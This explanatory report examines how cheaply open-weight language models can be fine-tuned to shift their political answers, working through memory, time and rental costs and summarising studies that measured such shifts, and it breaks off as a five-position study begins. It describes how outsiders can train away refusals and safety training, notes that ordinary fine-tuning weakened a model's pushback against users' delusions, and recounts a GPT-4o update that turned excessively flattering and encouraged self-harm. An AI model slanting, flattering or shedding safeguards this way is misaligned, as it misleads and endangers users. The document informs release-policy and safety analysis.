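# Cheap ideological fine-tuning of open-weight models and what it means for release policy

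## What fine-tuning is and what a release decision has to settle

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a small set of examples. Businesses use it to fit a general language model, a program that responds to text with text, to a narrower job such as drafting legal letters or answering questions about one company's products. The same procedure can tilt a model's political answers with little material. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) moved a commercial model to the right or to the left with 200 questions and answers about economics. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can do such training without the developer's knowledge. Some developers publish their weights and others keep them private. Anyone judging a release needs to know what fine-tuning can change and whether the developer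 can do anything about it once the weights are public.

### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that carry numbers. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. The model learns grammar and facts about subjects such as tax law through this process, rather than from rules and facts written in by programmers. Everything it can do depends on the values of its weights, so a copy of the weights is in practice a copy of the model.

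Developers train language models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, says pre-training takes the most data and computing power. Developers spend weeks or months training the network on billions or trillions of examples, usually to predict what comes next in a text, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and many facts but does not reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question by writing more questions.

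Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction training, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instruction pairs, each a request and the answer the model should learn to give. In preference training, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this order: pre-training, a "midtraining" round, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

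These stages use very different amounts of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two models in tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and 150 billion in the middle stages. Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, less than 1 percent of the total. SmolLM3, a smaller model, used 8 trillion tokens in pre-training, 3.2 trillion in the middle stages and 37.5 billion in post-training.

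*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that find most of a model's core knowledge comes from pre-training. Post-training largely determines how the model uses that knowledge. It sets the tone of the model's answers and how the model handles contested questions. It also trains in refusals, responses in which the model declines a request it classes as harmful.

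Fine-tuning by an outsider is one more training stage of the same kind, usually supervised training on instruction pairs. It either adjusts the model's weights or leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter. Nothing in the weights file separates the developer's safety training from the rest or locks it against change, so someone else can use different examples to train away what the developer's examples instilled. The developer's post-training is also a small part of the model's total training, which may help explain why a few hundred examples can have a large effect.

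### Open, closed and hosted models

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay private, and people can use it only through its developer's service. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every interaction with it. Open-weight does not mean open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions.

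Hosted fine-tuning is a middle case between open and closed models. The customer supplies examples, the developer runs the training and keeps the weights, and the customer can then send requests to the altered model. Graham and colleagues altered GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, in this way. A host can screen the examples, although the ones Graham and colleagues used passed moderation. A host can also end the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company notified developers on May 7, 2026 of changes to the availability of its self-serve fine-tuning. According to an email quoted in a customer's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run training jobs until January 6, 2027, and nobody can start one after that.

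A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could not withdraw those copies. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but anyone who kept the flawed one can still use it.

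Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional: the owner of a closed model can release its weights later, but no one can withdraw them after that. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes open-weight models, so this is not a claim made by opponents of openness. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) had already concluded from the same point that a risk assessment before release has to cover how other people could modify the model for misuse.

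Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. After release, the developer also loses the safeguards outside the model. On a closed service, filters check requests and answers, and staff can suspend an account. Someone who runs the model on a private computer can switch the filters off, and the developer doesn't see the requests, so any lasting protection must be in the weights.

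### Stance, refusals and capability

A cheap fine-tuning run can have three effects, which call for separate evidence:

- An ideological shift is a change in the political lean of the model's answers. Before the run, a question about income tax brings a survey of both parties' arguments; afterwards the model argues for one party's tax policy.
- A loss of refusals means that the model complies with requests it used to decline. It used to turn down a request for a rude limerick about a colleague, and now it writes one.
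- An added capability is something the model could not do before at all. It produced gibberish in a minority language, and after training on texts in that language it writes passable letters.

The model needed no new skill to write the limerick because it could already rhyme. Similarly, losing refusals exposes abilities the model gained in earlier training, so the seriousness of the loss depends on what those abilities are. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. The danger of removing refusals from a small model is therefore a poor guide to the danger of removing them from a large one.

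An ideological shift also draws on material already in the model. Text from the internet contains arguments for every mainstream tax policy, and a base model trained on it can produce any of them. Fine-tuning changes which ones appear by default. Graham and colleagues' results fit this account. Their economics training moved the model's answers on criminal justice and the environment, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original. A single arithmetic test cannot rule out changes in other skills, but there is no sign in this result that the model became more capable as it became more partisan. That a model can be made partisan cheaply is not evidence that it can be given expert chemistry skills cheaply.

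Success in blocking a capability also does not carry over to the other effects. Data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the original training data, is an example. Casper and colleagues read the research as showing that filtering out text on entire fields of science or engineering can build more durable safeguards into a model, but that filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. They do not discuss political stance at this point, but a stance looks much more like a propensity than like a field of science. A developer could therefore show that nobody can cheaply teach its model virology, even though anyone could still fine-tune the model to speak for a political party.

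The effects can still occur together. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. Graham and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on accurate food-safety advice written in the tone of a wellness magazine. The model's score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Someone who only wants to make a model partisan may therefore weaken its refusals too, and testing it only on political questions will not reveal the change.

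The amount of training data doesn't reliably indicate which effect a run has had. Small runs can add skill as well as change manners. Researchers have trained highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A reviewer therefore has to test for each effect directly, using political questions, requests the original model declined, and tasks the original model failed.

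### What "ideology" means in a model

Researchers who write about a model's ideology mean a pattern in its answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a relatively stable set of expressed positions, "not as claims about latent beliefs". Political scientists similarly place legislators on a left–right scale by their recorded votes, without knowing what they privately think. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from the United States Congress, rule on Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions that American voters had also answered. Repeated runs agreed closely. Many models that looked moderate overall combined strongly liberal positions on some subjects with strongly conservative ones on others, which a single left–right score would hide.

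In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) prompted models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. The same model's judgements varied between languages.

A person's political views usually stay roughly the same when a question is reworded, while a model's expressed positions depend heavily on the wording and on the role the prompt assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe each model as having a set of response patterns, one for each setting, rather than a single underlying ideology. Answers also depend on what the model is told about the user. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), describing the user as liberal or conservative moved answers in opposite directions, and stated ideology had a larger effect than any other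 biographical detail in every model analyzed.

Aldahoul and colleagues also avoid the word "bias", because it implies a distance from neutrality, and political neutrality has no settled definition. Measuring an ideological shift does not require one, because the original model serves as a fixed reference point and need not be neutral. Graham and colleagues ask the model the same question several times before fine-tuning and several times after, then subtract the average score before from the average score after. The comparison is fair only if the wording and the setting stay the same.

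### The question behind a release

A developer who is about to publish weights has to ask what their release would let people do that they could not do already, and whether any safeguard can survive release.

Marginal risk is the usual name for the risk a release adds to what closed models, earlier open models and older technologies already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps: specify the threat, establish the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of the risk the weights add, consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded at the time that there was too little research to characterise the marginal risk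 for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

For a political stance, the comparison gives no simple answer. A user can instruct a closed model to argue one side, and Graham and colleagues shifted a closed model through its developer's own service, so published weights are not the only route to a partisan model. The method also has a weakness, because each release may add little to the one before it while the total grows large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem, which no single release decision can deal with.

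Casper and colleagues state plainly that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can hope only to make the work onerous. Tse and colleagues accordingly want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights, and to treat the model's behaviour at release as a poor measure of the risk. They rate filtering training data among the most durable defences, because later users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned, although they can still supply the missing information in a prompt. It is hard to see an equivalent for political stance, because developers would have to filter out ordinary political argument, and a model trained without it could hardly discuss politics.

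A developer has four options. It can publish the full weights and accept whatever changes others make to them. It can remove hazardous material from the training data before training the model, then publish the weights. It can stage the release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026, when vetted security partners tested the model first, access then widened, and the weights were published only after the safety evaluations. Or it can withhold the weights and either offer the model as a service or not offer it at all. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open models, has adopted a policy allowing this for its most capable systems. Developers have made this choice alone and without shared standards, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and whether governments should restrict it became openly disputed in 2026.

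## What one training run costs in memory, time and money

Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes a graphics card (GPU) with enough memory to hold the model during training, and enough time on that card to process the examples. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of both. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 1,000 instruction pairs of about 500 tokens each costs about 30 cents in computing on a card rented in late 2026. The same arithmetic applies to much larger models, for which memory becomes the main obstacle.

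### Memory for full training

A GPU works on numbers held in its own memory, which ranges from 16 gigabytes (GB) on small data-centre cards to 288 GB on the largest. The model's weights are only part of what has to fit. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, counts 16 bytes per parameter when a developer trains every weight by the standard method. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same count and breaks it down:

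- 2 bytes hold the weight itself, as a 16-bit number.
- 2 bytes hold its gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change the weight needs.
- 4 bytes hold a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't wipe out small changes.
- 8 bytes hold two running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps for each weight.

For 8 billion parameters this comes to 128 GB, while the 16-bit weights alone take only 16 GB. The 128 GB excludes activations, the intermediate results the model produces while processing an example. *ZeRO* reports that standard software could not train GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a 32 GB card, even though its weights take only 3 GB.

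### LoRA adapters

Most of those 16 bytes are needed only because the weight will change. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter avoids most of that memory use because the original weights stay fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*.

A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and each layer multiplies its input by them. LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the run trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a reduction by a factor of 128.

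Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so every weight in W can still change, but not independently, because the whole change is a combination of only 16 patterns. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change of this kind. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently, which leaves a model of the original size and speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file.

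*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that rank-256 adapters on every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 have 0.70 billion parameters. The number is proportional to the rank, so rank-16 adapters have about 44 million, roughly half a percent of the model's total. At 16 bytes per parameter, they take 0.7 GB. With the 16 GB of fixed weights, training needs about 17 GB before activations, compared with 128 GB for full training. Hu and colleagues also reported a drop for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB.

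Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. Although they train far fewer parameters, the best adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction sets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. A run of 1,000 pairs is far below that limit. It contains 500,000 distinct tokens, or about 500,000 bits of information at Thinking Machines' estimate of around 1 bit per token. Even a rank 1 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, which could hold about 6 million bits, based on earlier research the company cites that found a network can store about 2 bits per parameter.

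### Quantization

With LoRA, the fixed weights take up nearly all the memory. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. It divides the weights in each small block by the largest one, then stores the nearest level for each weight and one scale factor for the block. If the largest weight is 0.080, a weight of 0.030 is scaled to 0.375 and becomes about 0.027 after rounding and rescaling.

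In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) combined this with LoRA. They placed the levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The software converts the stored levels back to approximate 16-bit numbers for each calculation. Training changes only the adapter, which stays in 16 bits. In their tests, models trained this way matched models trained in 16 bits.

At half a byte each, 8 billion weights take 4 GB. Actual memory use is higher, partly because of the scale factors. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5,048 megabytes (MB) for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.5 GB at half a byte per weight. Activations add little if the software recalculates them when needed instead of storing them all. For the same model, recalculation cut one large item from 567 MB to 18 MB per example. Their method reduced the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model from more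 than 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on one professional card. The 780 GB figure is equivalent to 12 bytes per parameter, so the usual estimate of 16 bytes is on the cautious side.

Saving memory can slow training. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a very small model (60 million parameters) on one 16 GB card. Four-bit storage cut memory use from 1.59 GB to 0.60 GB but lengthened the run from about 190 seconds to 442. Dettmers and colleagues reported no loss of speed compared with full 16-bit training on far larger models, so the slowdown may be smaller at 8 billion parameters. The method is still in use. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applied it to a biology task and describes it as bringing a model of several billion parameters within reach of a single commodity GPU.

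### Time

The length of a run depends mainly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D. Full training takes about 6ND operations, each a single multiplication or addition, which is about six per parameter for each token. The model uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter to read the token. Training then works backwards from the error in the model's output, which takes two more such pairs per parameter. One pair carries the error back to the layer below, and the other calculates how the parameter should change.

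Fixed weights don't need gradients of their own, so training an adapter takes about 4ND operations. The error still has to pass back through the fixed weights to reach the adapters in lower layers. For a square matrix of width n with an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines counts 2n² + 6nr multiply-and-add pairs per token, compared with 3n² for full training. At a width of 4,096 and a rank of 16, the adapter's 6nr term adds only about 1 percent to the 2n² term.

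LoRA should take a third less time than full training according to the formula, but Hu and colleagues measured about a quarter less time per token on GPT-3, where each card processed 43.1 tokens a second with LoRA and 32.5 without it. Both formulas omit the work of relating the tokens of a text to one another, which Thinking Machines notes can be significant for long texts, though pairs of 500 tokens are short.

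The example run can now be worked out:

- 1,000 pairs × 500 tokens × 3 passes = 1.5 million tokens
- 4 × 8 billion parameters × 1.5 million tokens = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations
- at 10¹⁴ operations a second, 480 seconds, or 8 minutes

The assumed speed is for a data-centre card such as Nvidia's A100, and a past training run supports it. *LLeMpower* (2024), a study of who can afford language models, reports that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 368,000 GPU hours to train. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ per second on each card. Meta's engineers had tuned that run carefully, so a hobbyist's run might reach a third of the speed and take 24 minutes.

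Pre-training the same 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is 15 million times as many as the fine-tuning run, and would take one card about 228 years at the same speed. The ratio depends on the model. For Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters and 5.93 trillion pre-training tokens, the same formula gives 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 5 million times as many as the fine-tuning run. The fine-tuning run is also far below any legal threshold based on training operations.

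### Money

Anyone can rent a card by the hour. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, the price page of one rental company, listed these rates for a single card in late 2026:

| Card | Memory | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | $0.27 |
| A40 | 48 GB | $0.59 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $2.09 |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | $4.39 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $5.29 |
| B200 | 180 GB | $7.99 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $8.99 |

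Runpod charges by the second, so 8 minutes on an A100 cost 28 cents. Downloading the model and setting up the machine also take rental time, and a full hour covering all of it costs $2.09. Pre-training at 7 × 10²³ operations would take 2 million card-hours, or about $4.2 million at the same rate. Price changes make no practical difference to the 8-minute run. The A100 price was the same in June 2026 as later that year. In June, Runpod also charged $10.49 an hour for a B300 and $8.99 for a B200.

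A card with a higher hourly price can cost less for the whole run if it finishes soon enough. *Understanding the Performance and Estimating the Cost of LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) models this trade-off between price and speed. The card's memory and the length of the examples determine how many examples it can process at once, which affects its speed. An H100 SXM at $4.39 an hour saves money over an A100 only if it works more than twice as fast.

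Hosted fine-tuning costs more, because the developer sets a price per token. *COSMOS* (2025), a paper on choosing training settings, gives OpenAI's price for GPT-4o as $25 per million training tokens. The example run would have cost $37.50 at that rate. An individual could still afford that, and wouldn't have to manage a machine.

### Larger models

For an ordinary model, memory and operations grow together. They don't for a mixture-of-experts model, because its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. All the experts must be in memory, but only the active ones add to the number of operations. The table applies the formulas to the same 1.5 million tokens. Its last row is an illustrative model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Thinking Machines says today's leading models have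 more than a trillion parameters.

| Model | Full training | Fixed weights, 16-bit | Fixed weights, 4-bit | Operations with an adapter | Card time at 10¹⁴ a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 8 minutes |
| 70 billion | 1,120 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 70 minutes |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion active | 16,000 GB | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 32 minutes |

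One A100 is enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model if the weights are stored in 4 bits, and 70 minutes on it cost $2.44. In 16 bits, the weights alone would fill an H200, so the run needs a B200 or two A100s. Fine-tuning all the weights would take at least fourteen A100s, not counting the memory for activations.

The same division gives the largest model that one card can hold. The 288 GB B300, the largest card on Runpod's list, can fully train a model of at most 18 billion parameters. With an adapter and 16-bit weights, the limit is 144 billion. With 4-bit weights it is about 450 billion, if storage exceeds the ideal half-byte per parameter by as much as it did for Dettmers and colleagues' 65-billion-parameter model, which took up 41 GB. Activations and the adapter lower all three limits somewhat.

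The trillion-parameter model far exceeds all of them. In 16 bits it needs eight B300s, which Runpod rents as a cluster at $10.79 per card, or $86 an hour. The computation would take eight cards only about 4 minutes, and loading 2,000 GB of weights could easily take longer. The user is paying for memory, and even two hours would cost about $173. In 4 bits, three cards would probably be enough. Full training needs at least 56 cards. Runpod advertises clusters of up to 64 with no commitment, and 64 cards would cost about $690 an hour. Splitting a model across many machines also takes engineering skill that an 8-billion-parameter run doesn't require, and for an amateur this may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

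### Hardware in published studies

Researchers who have fine-tuned models on political material used hardware in the range these estimates predict. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained models of 2.7, 7.3 and 8 billion parameters to express five American political positions. They used an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre card with 16 GB of memory, and stored the weights in 4 bits. The largest model's weights take about 5 GB in this format, which leaves room for an adapter and activations, whereas in 16 bits they would have filled the card.

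*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards the left and the right on a single A40 GPU. Training used 16-bit precision, so it needed an estimated 17 GB or so of memory plus activations, and the A40 has 48 GB. Runpod now rents an A40 for $0.59 an hour.

A third study is harder to use as a check because its descriptions of the hardware conflict. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to imitate partisan Reddit comments. One part of the paper lists a single 80 GB A100, and another lists eight A100s for about 2.5 hours. At late-2026 prices, 2.5 hours would cost about $5 on one card and about $42 on eight. One 80 GB card would have had ample memory, since the weights were in 4 bits. The paper also reports just under 40 million trainable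 parameters, close to the 44 million estimated above for a slightly larger model.

Fine-tuning runs on other subjects cost similar amounts. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) cites a 7-billion-parameter model that researchers adapted in under an hour on eight A100s, which would now cost less than $17. Dettmers and colleagues trained their 65-billion-parameter model for 24 hours on one 48 GB card, which would cost about $14 on an A40.

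### Costs outside the run

The training run is often the cheapest part of the project. Someone has to produce the examples first, and a person who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 pairs works for 167 hours, which costs more than $3,300 at $20 an hour. A language model can write them for far less. Runpod offers ready-to-use models at $1 and $10 per million tokens, so the 500,000 tokens in the example cost between 50 cents and $5, though someone still has to check them. Agiza and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to filter and write their data, so they needed more computing power to prepare the examples than the size of the trained model suggests.

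First attempts often fail, and finding good settings means repeating the run. *COSMOS* works through a case with GPT-4o in which one pass over a large dataset cost $1,775 and a full search over settings cost about $979,500, as much as some 550 passes. Its method for predicting results from small samples reduced the total to about $39,670. For a small dataset on a rented GPU, even a full search is affordable. One pass over the 1,000 pairs takes under 3 minutes, so 550 passes take about a day and cost around $51.

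Testing the result can take as much computing as training. Suppose a tester asks 500 questions ten times each, before and after the run, and each answer is 200 tokens long. The model writes 2 million tokens in total. Running a model without training it takes about 2ND operations, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶ here, which is two-thirds of the training run. The test will take longer than this count suggests, because a model writes one token at a time and leaves much of the card idle unless it answers many questions at once. Human judges cost more than the card does. Pazzaglia and colleagues had 16 people rate replies, and if each were paid $20 an hour, one person's hourly pay would cover more than nine hours on an A100.

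The largest expense is serving the model to the public, because the GPU has to stay on. *LLeMpower* estimates the daily cost by working out how many GPUs the model needs to fit in memory and multiplying their hourly price by 24. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits fits on a 24 GB GPU, and Runpod rents a suitable one for 50 cents an hour. That is $12 a day, or $360 for 30 days, which is more than a thousand times the cost of the training run. A 70-billion-parameter model on two A100s costs about $100 a day, and the trillion-parameter model on eight B300s costs about $2,070 a day.

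Fine-tuning doesn't cause that expense, since an unaltered open-weight model costs the same to run. Adapters can also share it, because one server can hold a single copy of the original weights and many adapters in memory, so versions with different politics can run on the same machine. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB stored this way, compared with 35 TB as separate models. The person who trained the model can avoid paying for a server by publishing the adapter. At rank 16, the file for the 8-billion-parameter model is about 88 MB, and anyone who already has the original weights can download it and run the altered model on their own card.

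## How many examples it takes to shift a model's politics

About 100 instruction pairs can shift a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on some political subjects. After 1,000 pairs on a single subject, the model's answers on that subject leaned as far as the training answers did. Both results come from *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which trained the same model on different amounts of data. Other researchers have used thousands or tens of thousands of examples, without reporting whether fewer would have been enough.

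### A thousand pairs on one subject

Chen and colleagues built a set of about 6,000 questions on six subjects in American politics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. In each experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 1,000 question-answer pairs on a single subject, with answers that all leaned the same way. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's service in the case of GPT-3.5.

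For Llama they used two A100 cards with 80 GB of memory each, which Runpod now rents for a total of $4.18 an hour.

To measure the result, the researchers asked each model the questions in the collection and had GPT-4 label every answer left, neutral or right. The bias score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. It runs from −1, when every answer leans left, to +1, when every answer leans right, so an ideological shift can be as large as 2. A score near 0 can mean that left-leaning and right-leaning answers balance out, rather than that the answers are neutral. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored −0.02 on immigration, with 50 percent of its answers leaning left and 48 percent leaning right. Only 2 percent were neutral, perhaps because the prompt asked for a clear political position.

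The table shows how right-leaning training affected Llama-2-7B's score on each subject. The scores are calculated from the shares of left, neutral and right answers that Chen and colleagues published. The third column scores the right-leaning answers in the training data the same way.

| Subject trained on | Llama-2-7B before | Training answers | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | +0.86 | +0.86 |
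| Economy | −0.66 | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | +0.35 | +0.34 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | +0.87 | +0.88 |
| Race | −0.83 | +0.50 | +0.51 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.34 | +0.34 |

On every subject, the model ended within 0.02 of its training answers, and left-leaning training produced an equally close match. Where the model stopped well short of +1, the content of the examples was therefore probably the cause, rather than their number. On gender and sexuality, for instance, GPT-4 labelled only 43 percent of its own "right-leaning" answers as right-leaning, and 49 percent as neutral.

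This match may partly reflect memorisation, because the test questions came from the same collection as the training pairs. But GPT-3.5 did more than repeat its training answers. After right-leaning training on race, it scored +0.69, higher than the training answers' score of +0.50.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on the Political Compass, an outside online questionnaire of 62 items that places people on an economic and a social axis. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet labelled the answers. Left-leaning training moved Llama-2-7B by 0.52 to 0.71 on the bias score, depending on the training subject. Right-leaning training moved it by only 0.03 to 0.34, but moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 0.63 to 0.89. A thousand right-leaning pairs on one subject thus changed Llama's answers on that subject a great deal, but its general politics much less.

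### A hundred pairs, and a 2 percent share

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 and 1,000 pairs about gender and sexuality to see how much the amount of data matters, then tested it on the economy, race and immigration. This test is harder than the one in the table because the shift had to spread to subjects outside the training data.

With 100 left-leaning pairs, the scores on the economy and race came close to −1, and the score on immigration fell from about 0 to about −0.7. Going from 100 pairs to 500 changed the scores little. The first 100 right-leaning pairs moved the model clearly to the right on the economy and race, and further pairs had progressively less effect. On immigration, however, 100 right-leaning pairs had almost no effect, and even after 1,000 the score was only +0.22, compared with +0.59 on the economy and +0.33 on race.

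Chen and colleagues' claim that 100 pairs robustly shift a model across topics is therefore too strong for right-leaning training. Their data may explain part of the difference. On gender and sexuality, GPT-4 labelled 98 percent of the left-leaning answers as matching their intended leaning, but only 43 percent of the right-leaning ones, so a set of 100 "right-leaning" pairs would have contained only about 43 clear examples.

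Political examples can also shift a model's politics when they are mixed into a much larger set of ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 political pairs with Alpaca, Stanford University's collection of 52,000 general instruction pairs, so about 2 percent of the total was political. The model's politics still shifted substantially. A business that trains a model on a large set of customer questions could therefore change the model's politics by accident if a small part of the set is slanted.

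This test always used 1,000 political pairs, so it does not show that 2 percent of a small set would work. Twenty slanted pairs in a set of 1,000 might have no effect. Training on Alpaca alone also moved the model somewhat to the left, so the right comparison is with a model trained only on Alpaca, not with the original.

### Whether larger models shift more easily

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2-XL (1.6 billion parameters), Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5, and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. The larger models did lean further in the intended direction after training. But Chen and colleagues assumed that GPT-3.5 has more than 13 billion parameters. The four models also come from three families, so something other than size could explain the order.

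The two Llama 2 models make the best comparison because they share their original training data. The 13-billion-parameter model shifted less than the 7-billion-parameter one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger model starting so far left that it had little room to move further. They may be right, but the claim about size then has no support from the only pair of models that are otherwise alike. A developer can't tell from these results whether a trillion-parameter model would need more examples or fewer.

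### Preference training with a few thousand examples

An example for preference training can have two answers, one preferred and one rejected, while an instruction pair has only one. For a political stance, the two answers can argue opposite sides of the same question.

Agiza and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using a single A40 card. Their instruction sets contained 9,000 right-leaning examples from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and 11,000 left-leaning examples from Reddit. The preference sets contained 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples, and a larger Llama model wrote the answers.

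GPT-4 scored the trained models' replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), with 10 as neutral. Two of the five test prompts are identical, so the test covered only four questions: the model's opinion of the Republican Party, of Donald Trump and of Bernie Sanders, and its own ideology. During right-leaning training, Llama's scores rose close to 20. Both kinds of training also moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass. Agiza and colleagues present these results as charts without a table of scores, so the size of the shifts is hard to judge or compare with other studies.

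The smaller preference sets worked, but this does not prove that preference training needs less data, because the two kinds of set also differed in quality. The instruction sets used real social media posts as answers, and models trained on them wrote short and sometimes incoherent replies. After left-leaning training, Mistral described its ideology as libertarian and ended with the stray words "can't afford it". Llama's replies after preference training were longer and better argued.

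Agiza and colleagues also trained a model on political text that they had not formatted as requests and answers, and found this an inefficient way to shift its politics. The number of examples is therefore an incomplete measure of what a fine-tuning run needs, because several thousand unformatted posts may shift a model less than a few hundred clear questions and answers.

### Five positions instead of two

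Paschalides and colleagues tried to move models to more specific political positions than left or right. They trained a separate version of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for each of five American positions: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right.

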